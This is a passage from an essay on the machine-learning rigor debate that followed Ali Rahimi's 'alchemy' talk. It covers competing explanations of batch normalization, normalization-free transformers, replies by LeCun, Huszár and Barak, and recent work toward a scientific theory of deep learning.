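*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) posed a more serious challenge. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable when the largest curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using every image at each step, and found that the curvature rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there, with or without batch normalization. In the MIT team's chart for the VGG network, trained at a step size of 0.1, the smoothness measure stays around 20, or $2/0.1$, with or without it.

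Santurkar and colleagues had reported a clear difference in smoothness for the linear network, but they had measured it over a distance 30 times longer than the steps taken in training. Cohen and colleagues found no difference at the real step length. They accept that smoothness over longer distances may be why batch normalization allows larger steps. But in their experiments, batch normalization also sped up training at the same step size, which smoothness along the path can't explain.

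### What the inventors already knew

In *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay*, Grosse (2021) rejects the claim that researchers knew almost nothing about batch normalization. He doubts that Rahimi meant it literally, but thinks much of the field took it that way. In his view, Ioffe and Szegedy designed the method from well-understood principles about normalizing inputs, and critics overlooked this part of the batch normalization paper.

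The main principle concerns the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Suppose a linear model has 100 uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1, and no constant term. If every input has a mean of 1, the loss curves 101 times as strongly in one direction as in the others, so gradient descent learns slowly in those other directions. Subtracting the means makes the curvature equal in all directions. The same problem arises inside a network because the commonly used function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, pushes the means of a hidden layer's inputs above zero. LeCun and two colleagues pointed out the problem in 1991, and Ioffe and Szegedy cite a 1998 tutorial by LeCun and others on the benefits of normalized inputs.

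The noise experiment seems to contradict this, because noise moves the means away from zero. Even without noise, the next layer's inputs aren't centred when batch normalization comes before the ReLU, which is where engineers usually put it. Grosse answers both points by looking at the normalization in the next layer. Adding 100 to each of the four numbers in the earlier example would leave their normalized values unchanged. Likewise, moving the mean of a layer's inputs adds the same amount to a unit's weighted sum for every example in the batch, and the next normalization subtracts it. So the noise could make the inputs unstable without bringing back the bad condition number.

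This is a good explanation of shifts that affect a whole batch equally. But the MIT team's noise also varied between examples, and subtracting the mean doesn't cancel that variation. Grosse, who says a conversation with Ioffe and Ian Goodfellow inspired the idea, suggested testing it rigorously as a class project.

Grosse also lists benefits that have nothing to do with the shift. Batch normalization prevents units from getting stuck at zero, and the randomness of the batches discourages overfitting. Ioffe and Szegedy had described effects of this kind, but they didn't separate them to see which mattered. Grosse believes they were unaware of another benefit, a gradual reduction in the effective step size. Doubling all the weights that feed a normalized unit doesn't change its output, so only their direction matters. Each gradient step is at right angles to the weights, so it makes them longer,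 and the longer they are, the less the next step turns them. In Grosse's simplified model, the weights start at length 1 and the gradient's length is 1 divided by theirs. Step sizes of 0.1 and 1 both shrink to an effective 0.007 after 10,000 steps, which helps explain why networks with batch normalization tolerate a badly chosen step size.

With so many effects, Grosse compares asking why batch normalization helps to asking a chemist what nitrogen does. The answer depends on the molecule.

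Grosse defends the inventors' engineering convincingly, but their explanation less so. The condition number depends on the value of the inputs' mean, whereas internal covariate shift is about changes in that mean. A network whose inputs had a constant mean of 10 would have no shift but would still train slowly. Grosse says in his slides that internal covariate shift is "not a great name". The direct evidence he cites that real networks have extreme curvature, and that batch normalization removes it, dates from 2019 and 2020, after Rahimi's talk. More was known in 2017 than Rahimi claimed, but he was right to ask for evidence.

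### Speculation presented as fact

Grosse's defence does not answer a complaint that Lipton and Steinhardt make in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They use Ioffe and Szegedy's 2015 paper as an example of speculation that readers mistake for explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy defined internal covariate shift as a change in the distribution of a network's internal values during training, but never said how to measure that change, so nobody could check whether batch normalization reduced it. Santurkar and colleagues later supplied a measure, but researchers have not agreed on a definition, so Rahimi's first question remains open.

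Lipton and Steinhardt also object to the name "internal covariate shift". In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. Nothing guarantees this inside a network, where an update to the earlier layers can give the same hidden value a different meaning. They also found later authors presenting the explanation as well known.

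The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026) still presents batch normalization as a way to resolve internal covariate shift. The course text *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (May 2026) gives both that explanation and the smoothness one, and calls smoothness "the more directly testable one".

Researchers are more cautious. *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) says that a full theory of how batch normalization stabilizes training "remains an open question". *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the smoothness account some theoretical support by proving that normalization can reduce the steepest slopes of the loss by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of normalization layers. But this is again a worst-case result, and training may never reach those slopes.

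### Transformers without normalization

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, mostly use layer normalization or a simpler relative called RMSNorm. These rescale the values within each example and ignore the rest of the batch. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced a replacement called Dynamic Tanh, which computes no means or variances:

$$y=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

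Tanh keeps small values roughly in proportion and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. The network learns $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Transformers with Dynamic Tanh perform about as well as normalized ones. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), a similar S-shaped function, Derf, did better than layer normalization, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences. The gains seem to come mostly from better generalization to new data, and less from a closer fit to the training data.

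So a transformer can train well without any layer that fixes the mean and variance of its internal values. *SCALAR* (2025) suggests that normalization helps mainly by squeezing extreme values. The replacement, Dynamic Tanh, is still related to normalization, however, and *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives it from RMSNorm. These results also explain little about why batch normalization speeds up training in a network like VGG, because layer normalization works differently. Grosse points out that layer normalization's centring step doesn't remove the extreme curvature that uncentred inputs cause.

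## How did the audience and the field respond?

Matthew Hutson reported in *Science* the following May that the audience applauded Rahimi for 40 seconds. Quartz reported that Recht's T-shirt read "Corporate conferences still suck", a homage to one Kurt Cobain wore on a 1992 magazine cover. Companies had by then turned NIPS into a place to recruit, with huge booths and lavish parties, and some attendees missed the smaller academic meeting. Rahimi's nostalgia for the old NIPS therefore probably appealed to people for reasons that had little to do with technical issues such as batch normalization. Some took up the slogan "Make Machine Learning Rigorous Again". Others replied that AI's rising accuracy proved that nobody has to understand every part of an algorithm.

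Zachary Lipton, who later co-wrote "Troubling Trends", called the talk "a rare critical talk" in a tweet shared by PennNETS (2017), a University of Pennsylvania engineering programme. Abel (2017), in *NeurIPS 2017*, felt "compelled to agree" with Rahimi, at least about deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. Joelle Pineau had spoken at the same conference about reproducibility in that area. Abel wanted researchers to ask not only which algorithm earned the most reward but also, for instance, how well an algorithm explored, how often it settled on a really bad strategy, and why.

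### LeCun's reply

The best-known objection came the next day from LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that recognize images. *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* granted that understanding is good, but argued that inventing new methods is another important goal and usually comes first. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. LeCun thought this was because theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. LeCun wrote that calling the field alchemy because theory hadn't caught up was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot", the physicist who later worked out the limits of steam engines.

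Rahimi and LeCun agreed that useful methods can come before the theory that explains them. Rahimi's own example was glass-making, which worked long before chemists could explain it. LeCun's examples don't show that inventors can do without careful experiments until the theory arrives, because the inventors he cited ran something like the simple experiments that Rahimi was asking for. The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel in 1901 and measured the lift of some 200 model wings before they designed the aeroplane that flew. Watt improved the steam engine after measuring how much steam a model of an older design wasted.

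LeCun also called the talk's attitude dangerous. He said the same attitude had led machine learning researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years, "despite ample empirical evidence" that they worked. Nobody could guarantee that training a neural network would succeed, he argued, so researchers turned to methods that came with proofs. He dismissed these as "glorified template matching", a description that fits kernel machines, and "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the prize-winning paper.

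Neural networks may have been neglected for reasons other than a demand for guarantees. Risto Miikkulainen, a longtime neural network researcher, told Quartz that researchers had the same ideas in the 1990s, but "now they work." Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the early results as mixed and thinks better hardware and large data sets were crucial to the later success. If so, researchers couldn't have got today's results from the computers of the time even if they had ignored proofs entirely. The demand for proofs may well have made the neglect worse, but LeCun offered no evidence that it was the main cause.

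LeCun compared the preference for provable methods to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He told Rahimi to "fix it" by working on the theory of deep learning instead of complaining that others don't. LeCun had himself organized and taken part in numerous workshops for deep learning researchers and theoreticians, many of them at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, and was co-organizing another for February 2018.

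### A plea for help

Rahimi replied six hours later with *Response to Yann LeCun*, in what Synced called a softened tone. He wrote that a year earlier Moritz Hardt, another machine learning researcher, had also told him to fix the problem. But he had found it hard to make progress with a small group, felt overwhelmed by the scale of the task, and meant the talk as "a plea for others to help".

Rahimi also argued that the problem was pedagogy, not a lack of theory: "Math for math's sake won't help." In his view, experts like LeCun build good models because they have developed intuitions from running more experiments than almost anyone. Their work looks like magic to newcomers because they talk about entire models instead of small building blocks. Rahimi wanted them to pass on what they knew in "pedagogical nuggets", meaning the simple experiments and theorems from the talk. He agreed that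 alchemical approaches are important because they speed the field up and fix immediate problems.

This made the request easier to accept, but it also changed the reason for it. In the talk, Rahimi wanted rigor because society was coming to depend on machine learning in health care and public debate, whereas in the reply he wanted it so that more people could become as productive as LeCun. Good lessons might achieve the second aim without the first, because an engineer can learn which settings usually work and still not know when the finished system will fail.

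LeCun was partly answering claims that Rahimi never made. He took the complaint to be about theoretical understanding, putting the word "theoretical" in brackets, but the talk had also asked for experiments. He warned against dropping methods that lack proofs, which Rahimi had not proposed, and in *An Addendum to Alchemy* Rahimi and Recht said they weren't asking for less invention. LeCun also objected to the suggestion that NIPS had been better in the old days, which was fair given Rahimi's nostalgia for the rigor police.

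In a second reply, also reported by Synced, LeCun agreed about pedagogy but doubted that anyone would find simple theorems about neural networks. There might be none, he wrote, for the same reasons that no general formula solves the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, or the three-body problem, which concerns three masses that attract one another. This is a serious objection to Rahimi's request for simple theorems, but it doesn't apply to his request for simple experiments, since engineers who can't solve the equations of a fluid can still test a wing in a wind tunnel.

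Yiran Chen of Duke University tried to reconcile the two sides, writing that LeCun had overreacted and that his position hardly conflicted with Rahimi's. In Chen's summary, Rahimi wanted stronger theoretical explanations, and LeCun thought deep learning could solve problems while theory lagged behind. This summary is accurate but incomplete, and it again treats Rahimi's request as one for theory. The two men still disagreed about whether short explanations of neural networks exist and how much of the field's effort should go into looking for them.

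### Strict tests for loose methods

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at Twitter, thought LeCun had made good points about engineering but had argued against things Rahimi didn't say. In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, Huszár pictures the field's knowledge as a graph, with methods as points and connections as lines. Researchers can add a new point, explain an existing one by connecting it to others, or fill a gap in a visible pattern. He thinks the field celebrates new methods and spends most of its time filling gaps, the safest way to produce papers, but doesn't reward explanation enough.

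Huszár also allowed that researchers may once have dismissed neural networks for lack of proofs, as LeCun said, but argued that by 2017 they were dismissing new ideas for lack of record-breaking results. His example was the original paper on generative adversarial networks, which create images by setting two networks against each other. He called it highly influential, but thought reviewers in 2017 would have rejected it because its pictures weren't pretty enough.

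He was comfortable with methods that lack a theory, but not with careless evaluation. Getting a new deep learning idea to work takes many attempts, and researchers tend to report the one that looks best. Suppose someone tries 20 variants of a method, none a real improvement, and chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of about half a point. On average, the best of the 20 will look 0.9 points better than it is. Beating a benchmark by that margin would be very weak evidence of an improvement, even if the researcher were honest.

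This is more precise than the talk's complaint, and it directly answers LeCun's defence of engineering, because engineers also need to know whether something works. Huszár cared partly because he had found theoretical problems with two published methods, scheduled sampling and elastic weight consolidation, and reviewers had replied that the methods did fine on real-world problems. People also argued that scheduled sampling must be correct because it had won a competition. Huszár thinks it is still a problem if a method works for different reasons than its inventors gave.

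Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, responded to LeCun's street light analogy in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. The word "alchemy" didn't offend him, since he had long used it in his teaching to describe cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman. He thought LeCun was right in one sense, and quoted Jack Edmonds, who had warned in a founding paper on efficient algorithms against letting rigid criteria hold up practical algorithms. But Barak defended looking under the light when the aim is to understand the terrain rather than find the keys, because one can start with the simplest case and then extend the work to less understood ones.

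Barak's defence fits the two-layer linear network that Rahimi showed, which is about as easy to analyse as a neural network can be. But the defence depends on somebody moving on to harder cases, and on those cases resembling the easy ones. A reader of Barak's post thought LeCun was attacking "a strawman theorist" who forbids people to use what they don't fully understand.

### "Winner's Curse?"

In the spring of 2018, Rahimi and three co-authors followed the complaint with advice in *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek et al., 2018), a short paper for a workshop at the ICLR conference in Vancouver. It argues that the field's standards of evidence haven't kept up with its pace. The title is a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The best of Huszár's many attempts is likely to be overestimated in the same way.

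Their evidence comes from cases in which other groups found that earlier work had missed improvements or insights for want of careful tuning or simple checks. In one case, which Hutson described in *Science*, researchers removed most of the complicated parts of a leading translation system, and it translated English into German and French better. The description fits the transformer, which dropped the step-by-step processing of earlier translation networks and later became the basis of large language models. If so, the example also supports LeCun's position, because the transformer was invented without a theory. But its designers did learn which parts mattered, which the builders of the more complicated systems had not.

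Sculley and colleagues recommend ablation studies, in which researchers remove a system's components one at a time and measure how much worse it performs without each. This takes less work than proving a theorem, and it would have been a natural test for many of the tricks that Rahimi complained about. It can mislead when two components do the same job, because removing either one seems harmless even though removing both would ruin the system.

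The paper also recommends that researchers report results by slice, or separately for different kinds of input. Suppose 90% of a medical system's cases are common and 10% are rare. An update raises its accuracy on the common cases from 90% to 92% but lowers it on the rare ones from 80% to 70%. Overall accuracy rises from 89% to 89.8%, while the error rate for patients with rare conditions rises by half. Of all the paper's advice, this comes closest to Rahimi's original worry about health care, and researchers can follow it without understanding why the system works.

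Hutson's report gave the argument a wider audience. Rahimi told Hutson that he was distinguishing a machine learning system that is a black box from a whole field that has become one. François Chollet, then at Google, complained that people relied on folklore to tune their systems, and Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind wanted less emphasis on competitive testing. LeCun again disagreed, worrying that moving too much effort from new techniques to basic understanding would slow innovation. He said that the field was doing engineering, which is messy. Live Science then covered Hutson's story under a headline that cited a "Google AI Expert" and called machine learning "No Better Than Alchemy". The headline went further than Rahimi, who had praised alchemy's practical results.

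### LeCun in 2019

In February 2019, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a one-day meeting on whether deep learning was alchemy or science. The announcement of LeCun's talk, *The Epistemology of Deep Learning*, included the question of how accurate the comparison with alchemy was. Lipton spoke about bad habits in machine learning papers, and Pineau about reinforcement learning results that other researchers struggle to reproduce. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a theorist, argued that the field still did not understand deep learning's fundamental properties and suggested studying simpler stand-ins for real networks and data.

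LeCun's abstract in the agenda for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019) repeats the list of inventions that preceded their theories but is more conciliatory. He calls deep learning "partly engineering science" and the effort to understand it "a kind of 'physical science'". He considers trial and error a legitimate but inefficient way to investigate, and writes that a theoretical foundation would greatly speed up progress. He also calls on the field to develop an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning.

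Most of LeCun's response is compatible with the talk, except for his reservation that general theories have limited practical use. Thermodynamics gives some support to this reservation, since it sets a maximum efficiency for any steam engine but doesn't explain how to build a good boiler. But this limit is useful too, because engineers can use it to decide when to stop looking for improvements.

### Alchemy as a label

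Kolter (2024) used the word "alchemy" with some affection in *Is this really science?*, a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks. The subtitle described the talk as "a lukewarm defense of alchemy."

Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, asks why deep learning is called alchemy when medicine and neuroscience, which also rely on incomplete theories, are not. He answers that deep learning lacks separate levels of explanation. A biologist can often place a question at the level of the cell or the molecule, but it is often unclear whether a neural network's behaviour comes from single units, the interaction of layers, the training method or the data. The features that networks learn are also hard to interpret, whereas an electron has a definite mass and spin.

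Medicine also has controlled trials, a difference that matters at least as much. By comparing patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, doctors can know that it works without knowing why. AI developers rely mostly on benchmarks, and Nguyen describes several ways these go wrong. A model may have seen the questions in training or learned a shortcut. In one well-known study, image classifiers recognized cows much more readily on grass than on a beach.

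Nguyen divides rigor into three kinds: clear concepts, scientific understanding, and reliable performance in practice. He argues that modern AI has advanced mainly through the third, because developers can measure performance on a benchmark and train systems to improve it without a theory of why they improve. He expects this approach to remain workable for building more general AI, but not for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the values of their designers or of humanity. Alignment also concerns what a system must never do, including in situations that nobody has tested. Good benchmark scores are poor evidence of how a system will behave in those situations, so developers need to understand systems well enough to anticipate failures. This is a better argument for Rahimi's conclusion than the one in the talk, where he appealed to high stakes without explaining why testing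 wouldn't be enough.

LeCun's reply has also come up in discussions of alignment. In one online debate, a commenter quoted it at length as a warning against forcing reality into existing theories. The commenter suggested that alignment researchers look instead at singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some of them hope will explain how neural networks generalize to new data. LeCun had been defending practice that theory has not yet explained, so his post is an odd one to cite in support of a mathematical theory. Another participant objected that singular learning theory wasn't invented to explain deep learning and covers learning systems in general.

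### A science of deep learning?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), written by fourteen researchers, mostly at American universities, is the most optimistic recent answer to the talk. They cite Rahimi among those who have wanted to make machine learning more systematic, a wish they trace back to 1988. They concede that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". But they think a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging and will look more like physics than like the proofs of classical learning theory. It would predict average behaviour and broad statistics rather than provide worst-case guarantees.

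They have an answer to LeCun's point about Navier-Stokes, although they don't mention him. Nobody can write down the path of a turbulent fluid, but engineers can predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent from a single quantity, the Reynolds number:

$$\mathrm{Re}=\frac{\rho vD}{\mu}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fluid's density, $v$ its speed, $D$ the pipe's diameter and $\mu$ the fluid's viscosity. The flow is usually smooth below about 2,000 and turbulent above about 4,000. Simon and colleagues hope to find similar shortcuts in deep learning and can already point to a few.

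One concerns the learning rate, the step size of training, which Chollet had named as a subject of folklore. Theorists write it as

$$\eta=\eta_0\cdot n^{c}$$

where $n$ is the network's width, and ask which exponent $c$ lets a network keep learning useful features as $n$ grows without becoming unstable. With the usual way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so engineers have to search again at every size. With the scaling that the theory recommends, the best $\eta_0$ hardly changes, and they can find it on a small, cheap model and reuse it on a large one. The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the recipe works so well at ordinary widths.

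Another line of work concerns gradient descent itself. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found by experiment that the largest curvature of the loss rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then stays there. Later work explained that above this value, the weights start to swing back and forth across the steep direction, which pushes them towards flatter regions and brings the curvature down again. It is still unknown why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks. The explanation is also most complete for training that uses every example at each step, which is not how engineers train large models. Still, this work is very close to what Rahimi had asked for, since it gave a short explanation of a puzzling measurement.

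Both models in Rahimi's talk also belong to this programme. Simon and colleagues call kernel methods and deep linear networks the two main "workhorse" models that theorists can solve exactly. The 2007 paper approximates kernel methods, and the network on which gradient descent stalled is a deep linear network. Barak's advice to start under the light has therefore had some success. But a deep linear network has complicated training and can represent only linear functions, while a kernel machine can represent complicated functions but trains simply. Real networks train in complicated ways and represent complicated functions, and apart from a few special cases, theorists still have no solvable model that does both.

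Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They argue that the interesting phenomena are recent, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences also took decades. They don't expect to explain a whole language model soon, but they think theories of its parts can be useful earlier. Their examples include Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, matrix-based alternatives to the optimizer Adam that have theoretical motivations. Nguyen cites their paper but says only that such work may be the beginning of a theory. Simon and colleagues themselves write that theory still "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".
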